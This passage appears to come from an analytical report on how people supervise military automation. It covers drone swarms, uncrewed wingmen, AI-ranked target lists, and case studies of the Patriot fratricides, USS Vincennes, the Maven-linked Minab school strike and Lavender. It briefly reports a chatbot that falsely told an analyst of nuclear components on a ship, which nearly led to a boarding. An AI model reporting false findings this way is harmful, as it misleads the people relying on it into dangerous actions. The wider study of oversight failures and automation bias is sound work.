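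Including the waiting time in the harder of two sessions cut the estimated fan-out by 36 per cent with the software that fired by itself, and by up to 67 per cent with the other designs. Most of the waiting, 63 per cent in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one, happened because people hadn't noticed that an aircraft needed them.

The people who received recommendations did worst. They kept trying to perfect the schedule, lost track of what the aircraft were doing, and could not effectively control even the four they had. Three people are far too few to condemn a design, but the result is a warning that operators need time to deal with advice, even when it is meant to save them time.

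### When everything goes wrong at once

The formula assumes that the robots are alike and that they get into trouble independently. In war they will often get into trouble together, because an enemy who jams one robot's satellite navigation will probably jam the others nearby.

If all seven robots raise an alarm together, the operator reaches the first one immediately and the last one after 90 seconds. The average wait is 45 seconds, which gives a fan-out of 2.5. The alarms would spread out again if every robot then worked normally for 90 seconds. But if the jamming continues and cuts the neglect time to 30 seconds, even an operator who never kept a robot waiting could handle only three. An armed force that measured neglect time in a quiet exercise and assigned seven robots to each operator would discover this limit only once the robots were being jammed.

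Fan-out may also depend on how many drones the operator was watching just before. Hunt and colleagues recruited 34 people online, showed them seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones, and asked for the colour of the one that vanished. When the number of drones fell slightly from one clip to the next, people tended to report a higher workload than when it stayed the same. Small changes had little effect on accuracy, but people did worse after the number jumped by eight or more.

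The differences were modest for the smaller changes, and the researchers accept that software could do most of this monitoring. Still, an operator who has just lost two drones may not find the job much easier, even with fewer to watch.

### One person and a hundred robots

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) say that one person can supervise far more than seven robots. They answer the question in their paper's title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, with a simple "Yes!"

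The evidence comes from OFFSET, a programme in which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, paid teams to develop swarms of small drones and ground robots for operations in cities. At the final field exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, two people usually took turns commanding one team's swarm through a virtual-reality headset. Printed tags around a mock town stood in for civilians, enemies, bombs and pieces of intelligence, and the robots had to find them and respond.

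Before each mission the team prepared a plan made up of "tactics", such as surveying the outside of a building. The commander started each phase of the plan and then ordered further tactics as information came in, but didn't steer the robots. Software could choose suitable robots nearby, which found their own routes and flew home when they had finished. In an article from Oregon State University, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes minor adjustments to it.

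This largely explains the large number. On 16 November, the team's opening plan for 91 robots contained only eight tactics. In terms of fan-out, the commander had eight tasks to supervise, as long as the software could handle the robots within each one.

When it couldn't, the work increased quickly. Robots blocked one another around the launch area, and the commander had to nudge them or give them new orders. Both commanders complained about having to pick vehicles individually. One felt "red lined" when the software kept mixing real and simulated drones, because launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety crew.

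The researchers estimated workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. Of 12,181 usable estimates from 12 shifts, 377, or 3.1 per cent, were above the threshold for overload (Adams and colleagues give 3.2 per cent). None was low enough to count as underload.

Some periods were harder than average. For the first 35 minutes on 16 November, important visitors were watching and the team wanted to keep as many robots moving as possible. The commander was overloaded in 16 per cent of the estimates for this period, and in under 5 per cent after the visitors left. The longest continuous overload, just over four minutes, came the next day, when the network was failing and the commander was trying to give orders to a much smaller group of simulated vehicles. It seems that a small group can be more work to command than a large one when the system is failing.

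The 3 per cent figure is rough. The researchers couldn't fit an eye tracker inside the headset, so for visual workload, probably one of the largest components, they used an average from a model of somebody supervising a single aircraft. The noise meter kept failing, so they filled the gaps with random values based on the good readings. Stress probably pushed some of the other estimates up. Both commanders were developers of the system with four years on the project, so a newly trained soldier might find the job much harder.

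The "100" also needs qualifying. On 16 November one commander sent out 103 different vehicles over two hours, but up to 30 were simulated, and many of the real ones were out of action at any one time. When the team deployed its largest number of real robots, 140, it used two commanders.

The commander also had help from people who changed batteries, watched for accidents, ran the software that passed on orders, and told the commander which tactics to use. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), another paper from OFFSET, lists five roles for a swarm: a commander who follows the situation, an operator who turns the plan into tactics, a health engineer who monitors the network and the robots, a field operations officer, and support staff. The US military had no specialty for swarm operators at the time. According to the paper, the job would probably fall to several existing specialties,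 including the Army's drone operators.

The OFFSET results are good evidence that a highly trained person can direct a large swarm by giving orders to groups, but much weaker evidence that the person could check what each robot had decided. The robots only had to read printed tags. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system recognising real objects might make more errors and so create more work for the commander.

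### Uncrewed wingmen and Ukrainian drone crews

A fighter pilot has less attention to spare than someone commanding a swarm from a building. The US Air Force still plans to have pilots direct uncrewed jets, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft. D'Urso (2026) reports in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that an F-22 pilot first took control of one in flight in early October 2026. Stassis (2026) reports in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that software from the company Shield AI has since flown several of them together and used tactics for fighting other aircraft beyond visual range.

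The drones seem to be progressing faster than the means for pilots to control them. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, warned on 1 December of a "massive cognitive load that is literally overwhelming" operators. Cropsey wants the pilot's decisions to be as intuitive as using a phone. The Air Force expects the first of these aircraft to enter service around the end of the decade, but it is not clear how many each pilot will direct, with past suggestions ranging from three to eight.

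The fan-out formula gives a rough idea of how demanding these ratios are. Suppose that flying and fighting take up half of a pilot's time, and that performance suffers when more than 70 per cent of it is occupied. That leaves 20 per cent for the wingmen. If each wingman needs 15 seconds of attention after every 90 seconds alone, it takes up 14 per cent of the pilot's time, so the pilot can manage only one. To direct three, the pilot would have to leave each alone for three and a half minutes between checks, and to direct eight, for nearly ten minutes. These inputs are invented, and a real pilot's workload varies enormously within a flight. A pilot in a dogfight may have no time for any wingmen, so the wingmen would need to carry on safely without new orders.

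Ukraine has used drone swarms in combat, on a much smaller scale than OFFSET. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units using software from a company called Swarmer typically flew three drones together with a crew of three: a planner, a drone operator and a navigator. Without the software, the same operation would have needed nine people. This is a large reduction for an army short of soldiers, but it still leaves one person for every drone. Some of the difference from OFFSET comes from who is counted, because the Ukrainian figure includes the planner and navigator, while the "single human" at Fort Campbell leaves out the team close by.

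### Who reads 6,000 recommendations?

Recommendations take up a supervisor's time, just as robots do. If each one takes 30 seconds to read and judge, a person who is busy no more than 70 per cent of the time can handle 84 an hour. If the software sends 300 an hour, the same person has about eight seconds for each. That might be enough time to notice that a target is in the wrong country, but probably not to find out how old the radar report is.

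Software can produce far more than 300 options. In DASH 2, one of the Air Force's experiments with battle managers, AI tools generated roughly 6,000. At 30 seconds each, one person would need 50 hours to read them. Fifty people could read them all in an hour, but each would see only 120, and somebody would then have to compare the best option from each person's share.

In practice, software ranks the options and the crew sees the top few. Reading three takes only a minute and a half, but the ranking depends on settings such as the penalty for delay in the coastal case. The crew there had only two options, so they could see both and disagree with the ranking. If there were 6,000, the same setting could fill the shortlist with fast, less certain attacks, and the crew might never learn that a slower, better one existed. Much of the judgment would then be made by whoever set the penalty and the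 length of the list, possibly an engineer at a contractor, and possibly months earlier.

This can be harmless, since many of the 6,000 options may be almost identical, such as the same attack with a different tanker, and a commander loses little by not seeing them all. Human staffs have also always thrown out plans before the commander saw them. But a commander can ask a staff officer why a plan was dropped, and can learn over time which officers are too cautious. To do the same with software, the crew needs to see its settings and which options those settings excluded.

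An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that human review adds little unless the reviewer redoes the AI's work, which leaves little point in using the AI. It says a reviewer can catch obvious errors, but nobody can verify the reasoning behind a target list at the speed of an operation. When reviewers can't keep up, it recommends either slowing or narrowing the system until they can, or admitting that the decision is effectively autonomous and designing the controls accordingly.

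The dilemma is somewhat overstated, because checking an answer is often much quicker than producing it. An analyst might need hours to find one launcher in a day's drone footage, but only a few seconds to see that a vehicle the software labeled a launcher is a fuel truck. A quick check like this can catch errors that are visible in the recommendation itself, but it won't reveal a good option that the software left out.

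A person can look for good options that the software has rejected by reading a random sample of the rejects. Reading 120 of them takes an hour. If 2 per cent of the rejected options belonged on the shortlist, the sample would contain at least one of them about 91 per cent of the time. Finding one would show that something was wrong with the ranking, although the sample would miss most of the other good options. A crew can't spare an hour during a battle, so somebody would have to do this before the software went into use, and again whenever its settings changed.

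## What happened when crews supervised fast systems in war?

Crews in combat rarely have time to check a sample of what their software left out. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. In 2003 Patriot missile crews shot down two allied aircraft over Iraq. In February 2026 missiles hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab after software called Maven had recommended the site as a target.

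The evidence is much better for some of these cases than for others. Investigators reconstructed the Vincennes shootdown almost second by second from the ship's data tapes. Only a short summary of the main American study of the Patriot cases is public, but a psychologist who worked on the system for decades has described what went wrong. The Pentagon has not released its findings on Minab, so much of that story comes from unnamed officials.

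### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that can shoot at aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its radar tracks objects and its software classifies them. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise the launch, which puts the operator in the loop. In automatic mode the system fires unless somebody stops it, so the operator is on the loop. The crew can also abort a missile in flight.

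During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined both incidents and a third in which an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars like Patriot's. British investigators found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and that the Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed. They thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

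The F-18 was lost partly because of a precaution commanders took after the Tornado incident. Hawley (2017), a psychologist who worked on Army air defence for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* that commanders wanted a second look before anything fired. They had batteries put their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. When radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". The officer only meant to prepare, but the first available launcher fired by itself. The missile's seeker searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found the F-18.

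The precaution had turned the launcher switch into the button that approved an attack, and the officer either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and based on hindsight, and doubts the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had fired at an aircraft.

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Patriot batteries received little information from other radars and headquarters, so they could be "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, and its crews had learned to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles and many friendly aircraft were in the air.

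The crews had some reason for their trust. They engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, eight successfully and one probably so, and none of the missiles did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, over 4,000 for every missile engaged. The Defense Science Board estimated that the roughly 60 batteries could have sighted friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million sightings, software that mistook only one in a million for a threat would still produce two false targets.

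Hawley counts 11 engagements in all, so those two mistakes were 18 per cent of them. A system can therefore be right about almost everything in the sky and still be wrong in nearly a fifth of the cases where it fires. (The one-in-a-million rate is hypothetical, and there may have been other false targets that crews declined to engage.)

Hawley puts more weight on how the Army prepared its crews. Engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where a radar has fewer friendly objects to mistake for threats. The Army at first instructed crews not to use the mode. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army came to rely on the mode, while cutting training and using less experienced crews. Training consisted largely of what the Army's investigators criticised as "rote drills".

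Hawley had warned the Army about these problems in a 1992 paper that it ignored, so he is not a neutral source. But the Defense Science Board also found that crews had learned to trust the software too readily. The evidence supports a diagnosis of automation complacency, though the crews were doing what the Army had taught them. It also supports criticism of the system's design, because in automatic mode even a sceptical crew had few ways to influence how the system chose its targets and could do little except stop it.

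The Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added checks before firing, and taught trainees to question the software's classifications. But when Hawley wrote in 2017, training was not much longer, and the Army still moved operators to other jobs before they became really proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events didn't follow the script. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", and was no longer sure how much training would be enough.

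### USS Vincennes, 1988

The Patriot crews trusted software that was wrong, whereas the Vincennes had largely correct data that the crew misread or didn't look at.

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. About seven minutes after first detecting the airliner on radar, the ship shot it down with two missiles, killing 290 people.

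The ship's combat system, Aegis, could track many aircraft at once, but people had to work out what they were. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) describes the inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. Investigators found large differences between the ship's tapes and the crew's reports.

| | Aegis data | Crew's report after the shootdown |
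|---|---|---|
| Transponder signal | Civilian | Military, matching an Iranian F-14 fighter |
| Altitude | Climbing to 13,500 feet | 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | 383 knots | 445 knots |

Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. Besides approving or stopping an attack, the crew could use that time to question the transponder again, read the aircraft's altitude from their consoles, check a timetable of airline flights, and send radio warnings. They sent several warnings and got no answer. Rogers had intended to fire at 20 miles but held off, partly because the ship had detected no fighter radar. The ship launched its missiles when the Airbus was about ten miles away.

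The transponder mistake probably came from an awkward control. An operator had to set the distance at which the equipment picked up replies, and the setting didn't move with the aircraft. The operator left the distance set near the airport, so the military signal may have come from another plane on the ground. The signal appeared only once or twice, but the operator announced an F-14 and somebody put that label on the ship's large screens.

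The altitude mistake is harder to explain. A petty officer, whose screen would have shown the aircraft climbing, kept calling out that it was descending. A Navy medical team suggested the cause was "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening misperceive information that doesn't fit their expectations. The crew had reason to expect an attack, since intelligence reports had warned of one that weekend and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas.

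Lieutenant Commander Scott Lustig, who was advising Rogers on air defence, passed the report on without checking it, as the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* recounts. He told investigators, "I had no reason to doubt them." General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, wrote that a quick look at the console in front of Lustig would have shown the aircraft climbing.

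Some of the false numbers may have come from a different aircraft. The Vincennes first reported the Airbus to other ships as track 4474, and the track number then changed to 4131. About two minutes before the launch, an operator called up 4474 for five seconds and got data on an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots, close to the speed the crew later reported for the Airbus. Some later accounts blame the reused number for the confusion. This could explain the speed, but it doesn't explain the altitude well, because the other aircraft was at 11,900 feet.

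An officer in the room saw the aircraft slowly climbing, jumped up and correctly called it a "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the call. Two people on the nearby frigate USS Sides recalled identifying the aircraft as an airliner carrying pilgrims and telling an officer, but that officer did not remember hearing it.

The design of Aegis made the crew's mistakes easier to make. Its large screens could not show altitude in real time, so to tell whether the aircraft was climbing, the crew had to read a number on a small display, remember it, and read it again. One large screen showed the 20-mile-wide airway as a single line, and Rogers found it suspicious that the Airbus was three or four miles from the centre. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended looking into a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the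 large screens.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. Crist thought the last one "may have been pivotal". Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. Crowe thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered, and was low enough to attack. Crowe had at first wrongly told the public that the plane was diving and outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

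Crowe is right that a climbing aircraft can still be a threat. But Rogers listed the reported descent among the reasons for firing, so it may have influenced the decision.

Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as a case of under-reliance on a machine. That is roughly right, although the officers who mattered most listened to a colleague and never looked at the computer's altitude reading, so they did not knowingly reject it. More automation might not have saved the Airbus either. Before anyone mentioned an F-14, an operator had already labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy", and a system programmed to fire at any aircraft with that label that kept approaching would also have fired.

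### Maven and the school in Minab, 2026

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, drone footage and intelligence reports and helps staff identify targets. It is a decision support system, so people still decide what to strike. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus that cites Reuters, says Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

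On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. In March, Michigan Public (2026) reported, citing an unnamed official, that a preliminary US assessment had found the United States at fault. By June the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base, according to Airwars.

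The school stood beside that base, and American databases listed the whole site as military. Commercial satellite images are the best public evidence that this listing was out of date. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports that builders had apparently finished separating the school from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

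Accounts of what happened inside the military are less certain. Torpey summarises a Bloomberg investigation that relied on officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review. The officials said staff had put the site into Maven with other candidates, and that it came out as a recommended target for the first day. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The officials also said that some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old records or contradictions, though nobody has explained why they expected this.

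If the officials are right, some of the staff treated the absence of a warning as evidence that the target was sound. This is automation bias, but unlike in the Patriot failure, the staff were relying on a check that apparently did not exist. However, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts about outdated intelligence, and that senior officers ignored them for "expediency".

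The two accounts may concern different software or different people. The remedy depends on which is right. If the software lacked a warning, one could be added, but officers who ignored the existing warnings might well ignore another.

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. This is compatible with the officials' account, since software can work as designed while its users misunderstand what it checks. A person familiar with the work said Palantir has since added features that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and that they have already found some. This suggests such a check was feasible, though it might not have caught this mistake.

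The military was also moving fast, hitting more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. By 11 March it had hit 5,500, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Bloomberg's sources said the pace left less time for additional confirmation. How long anyone spent on the Minab site is not public.

Checking each of the first 1,000 targets for signs of civilians would have taken about 167 hours at ten minutes per target. Ten minutes is a guess, but it might have been enough to find a school on Google Maps. Ten people could have done the work in just over two eight-hour days, while one person would have needed about four working weeks. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and none of the Pentagon's civilian harm teams reviewed the site before the strike.

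The shortage of time was also partly a choice. The Patriot and Vincennes crews believed something was coming towards them, but the United States decided when to start this war. There are military reasons to hit many targets at once, before the enemy can move people and launchers, but those reasons don't apply very well to a building that had stood in the same place for years.

Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 or earlier showing that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Those figures are relevant to finding a launcher in drone footage but have little to do with Minab, where the reported problem was an old database entry. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, works with Maven to identify points of interest but "does not directly create targets". Investigators considered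 whether AI models were to blame, but their conclusions aren't public.

Torpey also mentions a case with more evidence that the model itself was wrong. A special operations analyst used a chatbot that falsely reported nuclear weapon components on a Chinese-flagged ship bound for Iran, and US forces nearly boarded the ship.

In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack, having failed to do "everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military target. The finding is not a court verdict. The Pentagon declined to comment on it.

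The Pentagon's own review remains secret. Members of Congress said that an officer submitted a first version in April and that Central Command then held on to it, according to Egypt Independent. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. Members of Congress pressed the Pentagon that month to publish the review (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September, according to Torpey, officials said the full report had been nearly complete for months, but a Pentagon spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation. Without the review, outsiders don't know what Maven displayed about the school, who approved the strike, or what that person checked.

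Witnesses at a hearing on 16 September warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Minab is consistent with that warning, but we can't tell from it whether the person who approved the target had too little time, too little information, or enough of both and didn't use them.

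### Lavender and the 20-second review

The best-known claim about hurried approval comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli military had used a program called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target, and sources said the main check was whether the person was male. They also said the army knew from a sample that about 10 per cent of the people marked had been marked by mistake.

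The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify or predict who is a militant. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said it was not a list of people its forces could attack. It said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the conditions of international law.

No published inquiry has settled the dispute. The two sides contradict each other about what Lavender did, but less clearly about the review, because a required independent examination can still be short. If the officers are right, the check could catch a woman whom the software had marked by mistake, since they said the armed groups had no women in their fighting ranks. It would not catch a man marked by mistake because he shared a militant's name or had inherited the militant's phone.

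### What might have prevented these failures?

Nobody can rerun these cases, so the answers below are judgements. Lavender is missing because the facts are too disputed.

| Case | Better interface | More training | More time | Another crew member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | Perhaps, by showing doubt about the label | Probably, with practice on false alarms | Probably, because the label would have changed | Only with outside information |
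| F-18 | Very likely, by warning that "ready" meant "fire" | Probably | Perhaps | Probably, if watching the system's mode |
| Iran Air 655 | Probably, by showing the climb on a large screen | Perhaps, in checking spoken reports | Perhaps | Only if the captain listened |
| Minab | Perhaps, by flagging old records | Perhaps, on what Maven doesn't check | Probably, if staff used it to check | Probably, with authority to hold the target |

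More of the same training would not have helped the Patriot crews much, because the drills encouraged trust in the system. The Vincennes had the highest readiness ratings, although it had missed two exercises for ships bound for the Gulf because the Navy sent it early. Its crew needed practice doubting one another's reports during a fight, which is harder to provide than practice operating a console.

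The F-18 incident is the best argument here for having someone like an AI operator. Someone responsible for knowing the software's mode could have pointed out that "ready" would mean an immediate launch. A clear on-screen warning might have done the same more cheaply, but only if the designers had foreseen that commanders would use the launcher switch this way.

Adding people can make supervision harder. On the Vincennes, so many of the crew had joined the main internal voice circuit that it was difficult to pass information. A more experienced officer might have helped. Crist thought that putting an inexperienced one in a key air defence post had removed a check on the reports. At Minab, another reviewer looking only at Maven might have seen the same old label as everyone else. To help, the reviewer would have needed recent images or a map, and the authority to take the school off the list.

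Waiting would also have been much less risky at Minab than in the other cases. If the Tornado had been a missile, a delay could have killed the Patriot crew, and Rogers had the same worry about his ship. The site at Minab was fixed, so the strike could have waited until somebody had looked at a newer picture.

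## What can an operator do besides approve and stop?

An operator who wants a newer picture of a target can't request one on a screen that offers only "accept" and "reject". Engineers have designed many other ways for people to influence software, before it starts and while it is running. Most of them take up the operator's time, and all of them can fail.

### Setting goals and limits beforehand

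Managers rarely approve every step their staff take. They say what they want, rule some things out, and leave the rest to the staff. Christopher Miller, a researcher at the company Smart Information Flow Technologies, thinks people should direct uncrewed vehicles in the same way. Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, lists five kinds of instruction. In the coastal case they might be:

- a goal, such as "destroy the launcher"
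- a plan, such as "search the road from north to south, then strike"
- something to avoid, such as using the ship's last six missiles
- something to include, such as a second look by the drone before launch
- a policy, such as "each minute of delay costs three points"

Software has to report when it can't achieve a goal, follow a plan or respect a limit. But a policy only defines which outcomes are better, so the software can always pick the best option available and has no failure to report, even when a penalty for delay is badly chosen.

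Miller's team built a policy system for sharing out radio and network capacity on the battlefield. A commander might give weather requests an importance of 0.2, but give 0.8 to a reconnaissance unit's requests for weather data from a particular satellite. The software applies the first rule that matches, so the specific rule has to come before the general one. If someone reverses the order, the reconnaissance unit's request drops to 0.2, and the unit may never find out why its data is late.

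Senior commanders can also modify the score. In one of Miller's examples, a unit's commander rates a request at 0.9, the next commander up overrides this with 0.5, and the one above rates it at 0.7 and averages that with the 0.5 to get 0.6. This is how a chain of command is supposed to work, but it means no single person chose the final number.

### Calling a play

Sports teams save time by agreeing on plays in advance, so that a coach can call out a name and the players know roughly what to do. Miller's Playbook applies this to uncrewed combat aircraft. In the prototype, the operator picks a mission such as "Airfield Denial", then has to mark a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point on a map. The software already has a template for the mission, which includes flying in, attacking and flying out, and perhaps suppressing air defences.

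The person can then press "Finish Plan" and let the software work out the rest, or add more detail, such as which aircraft to use, how high they fly, and whether they fly in formation. The software returns a complete plan or reports that it can't make one, for example because the target is too far away for the aircraft's fuel. A workable plan for several aircraft can take as few as five selections. The swarm commanders at Fort Campbell worked similarly, ordering "tactics" instead of steering robots.

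A play can fail because its built-in assumptions don't fit the situation. An airfield mission normally starts with a take-off, which makes no sense if the aircraft is already circling nearby, so the software has to recognise which steps to skip. The enemy may also do something nobody has written a play for, and the prototype had no way to create a new type of mission. Miller acknowledges that delegating to a badly trained subordinate can be more work than doing the job oneself, and that the same could be true of software.

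No one had yet rigorously tested the prototypes with people. Miller and Raja Parasuraman later developed the theory in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation delegation interfaces*, and Parasuraman's team tested a simple version in a game of capture the flag. In the three experiments in *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005), people supervised up to eight simulated robots against an equal number of opponents, using plays, manual control or both. As the title indicates, the flexible interface improved performance. But a good set of plays is much easier to write for a game with fixed rules than for a war.

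### Asking what would change the answer

An operator who doubts a recommendation could ask for alternatives. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), a design for the Brazilian armed forces, describes software that suggests several routes for a convoy and explains the advantages and risks of each. The software must also show which data it used. The design still requires human approval for anything that could affect operations or weapons, so an armed force can give operators these options and keep the approval step.

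It can be even more useful to ask which assumption would reverse the recommendation. In the coastal case, each weapon's score is its percentage chance of success minus a penalty of *d* points for each minute of delay:

Fighter: 85 − 9*d*

Ship's missile: 75 − 4*d*

The two are equal when *d* is 2, so the software could display "ship's missile, unless the delay penalty is below two points a minute". The crew would then only have to judge whether a parked launcher is urgent enough to justify a penalty above two, without knowing the exact figure. At the current setting of three, the fighter would also score higher if it could arrive in less than seven minutes and 20 seconds, or if the missile's chance of success were below 70 per cent.

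This is especially helpful for plans, which are hard to judge right or wrong. Pfaff (2026) points out in *From Reliability to Fit* that an operator can in principle verify whether a vehicle is a launcher, but can't verify a prediction of what the enemy will do. Even the outcome may not show whether a plan was good, since the best one available can still fail and a poor one can succeed by luck. Pfaff, who works at the US Army War College, expects soldiers to spend more of their time challenging and adapting what machines produce. This is easier for a crew that knows which assumptions the plan depends on.

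But the method can only test assumptions that the software represents. Neither formula includes the possibility that the vehicle is a fuel truck. If it is, both options are bad, and no change to the penalty will reveal that.

### Correcting inputs and changing thresholds

Sometimes the operator has information that the software lacks. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes planning software that accounts for three constraints, one of which no longer matters, according to intelligence reports. An operator who can see the constraints can tell the software to ignore that one and plan again.

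An operator can also answer questions from the software. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) describes a robot, designed by Terrence Fong, that sent its operator questions such as "Are these rocks?" and "Can I drive through?" If the operator didn't answer in time, the robot decided for itself. This arrangement is sensible for a robot that might get stuck, but it would be much more dangerous in a weapon.

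Corrections can make things worse, as the mistaken "F-14" label did on the Vincennes. A correct entry is useless if it doesn't reach the people who need it, as with the analyst's notes on the Minab site. Software should therefore show who made a correction and when, and pass it on to every program that uses the record.

Operators can also change how sure the software must be before it raises an alarm or applies a label. The right threshold depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes is. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) gives an example in which labelling a harmless track "hostile" carries a penalty of 8 and missing a hostile one carries a penalty of 12. To minimise the expected penalty, the software should call a track hostile when the probability that it is hostile is above 8/(8 + 12),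 or 40 per cent. If a commander decides that the false alarm is ten times as bad as the miss, the threshold rises to 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

A crew that adjusts the threshold by experience may set it badly wrong, because the crew sees every false alarm but not the threats the software fails to flag. Raising the threshold after a night of false alarms will reduce the number of alerts whether or not the change is safe.

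### Moving work between person and machine

In adaptive automation, the software takes over some tasks when the operator is busy and returns them when the workload drops. In what is usually called adaptable automation, the operator decides when to hand tasks over and when to take them back. This gives the operator more control, but making those decisions takes attention when the operator has the least to spare.

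Canada's Department of National Defence supported work by Kaza and colleagues on software that labels some radar tracks in a batch itself and refers the others to an operator, who judges each one afresh. For each track, the software compares the expected loss from deciding alone with the expected loss from asking the operator, whose accuracy falls as referrals increase. It refers the tracks for which asking would reduce the expected loss most.

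The table uses their penalties of 8 and 12 for the two mistakes, plus 0.5 for each referral. It assumes that an operator with few tracks correctly labels 90 per cent of hostile tracks and 90 per cent of harmless ones, and that a busy operator correctly labels 70 per cent of each. Both accuracy figures are invented.

| Chance that the track is hostile, according to the software | Expected cost if the software decides | If an operator with few tracks decides | If a busy operator decides |
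|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| 20% | 2.4 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 40% | 4.8 | 1.5 | 3.4 |

The software should never refer the 5 per cent track. It should refer the 20 per cent track only if the operator has time, and the 40 per cent track whether or not the operator has time. In an experiment where people classified tracks on a simulated radar screen under time pressure, this method did significantly better than one that chose referrals without regard to the individual tracks.

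The method depends on the software assigning low confidence to labels that are likely to be wrong. If it assigns 99 per cent confidence to a wrong label, the decision will be automatic and the operator will never see the mistake. An armed force could reduce this problem by also referring a few tracks to the operator at random, though this would take up some of the operator's time.

Operators can also lose track of who is doing what, as the officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready" apparently did. Johnson and colleagues argue that it is hard to know which tasks to move between person and machine, and when, and to predict how the change will affect everything else. They prefer to start from how the two depend on each other.

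### Observability, predictability and directability

Johnson and colleagues' approach, coactive design, identifies tasks that one party can't do alone and tasks it could do alone but would do better with help. For example, a robot might recognise a coffee mug most of the time, and a person could help with the rest. Designers then work out, under three headings, what the two need in order to cooperate.

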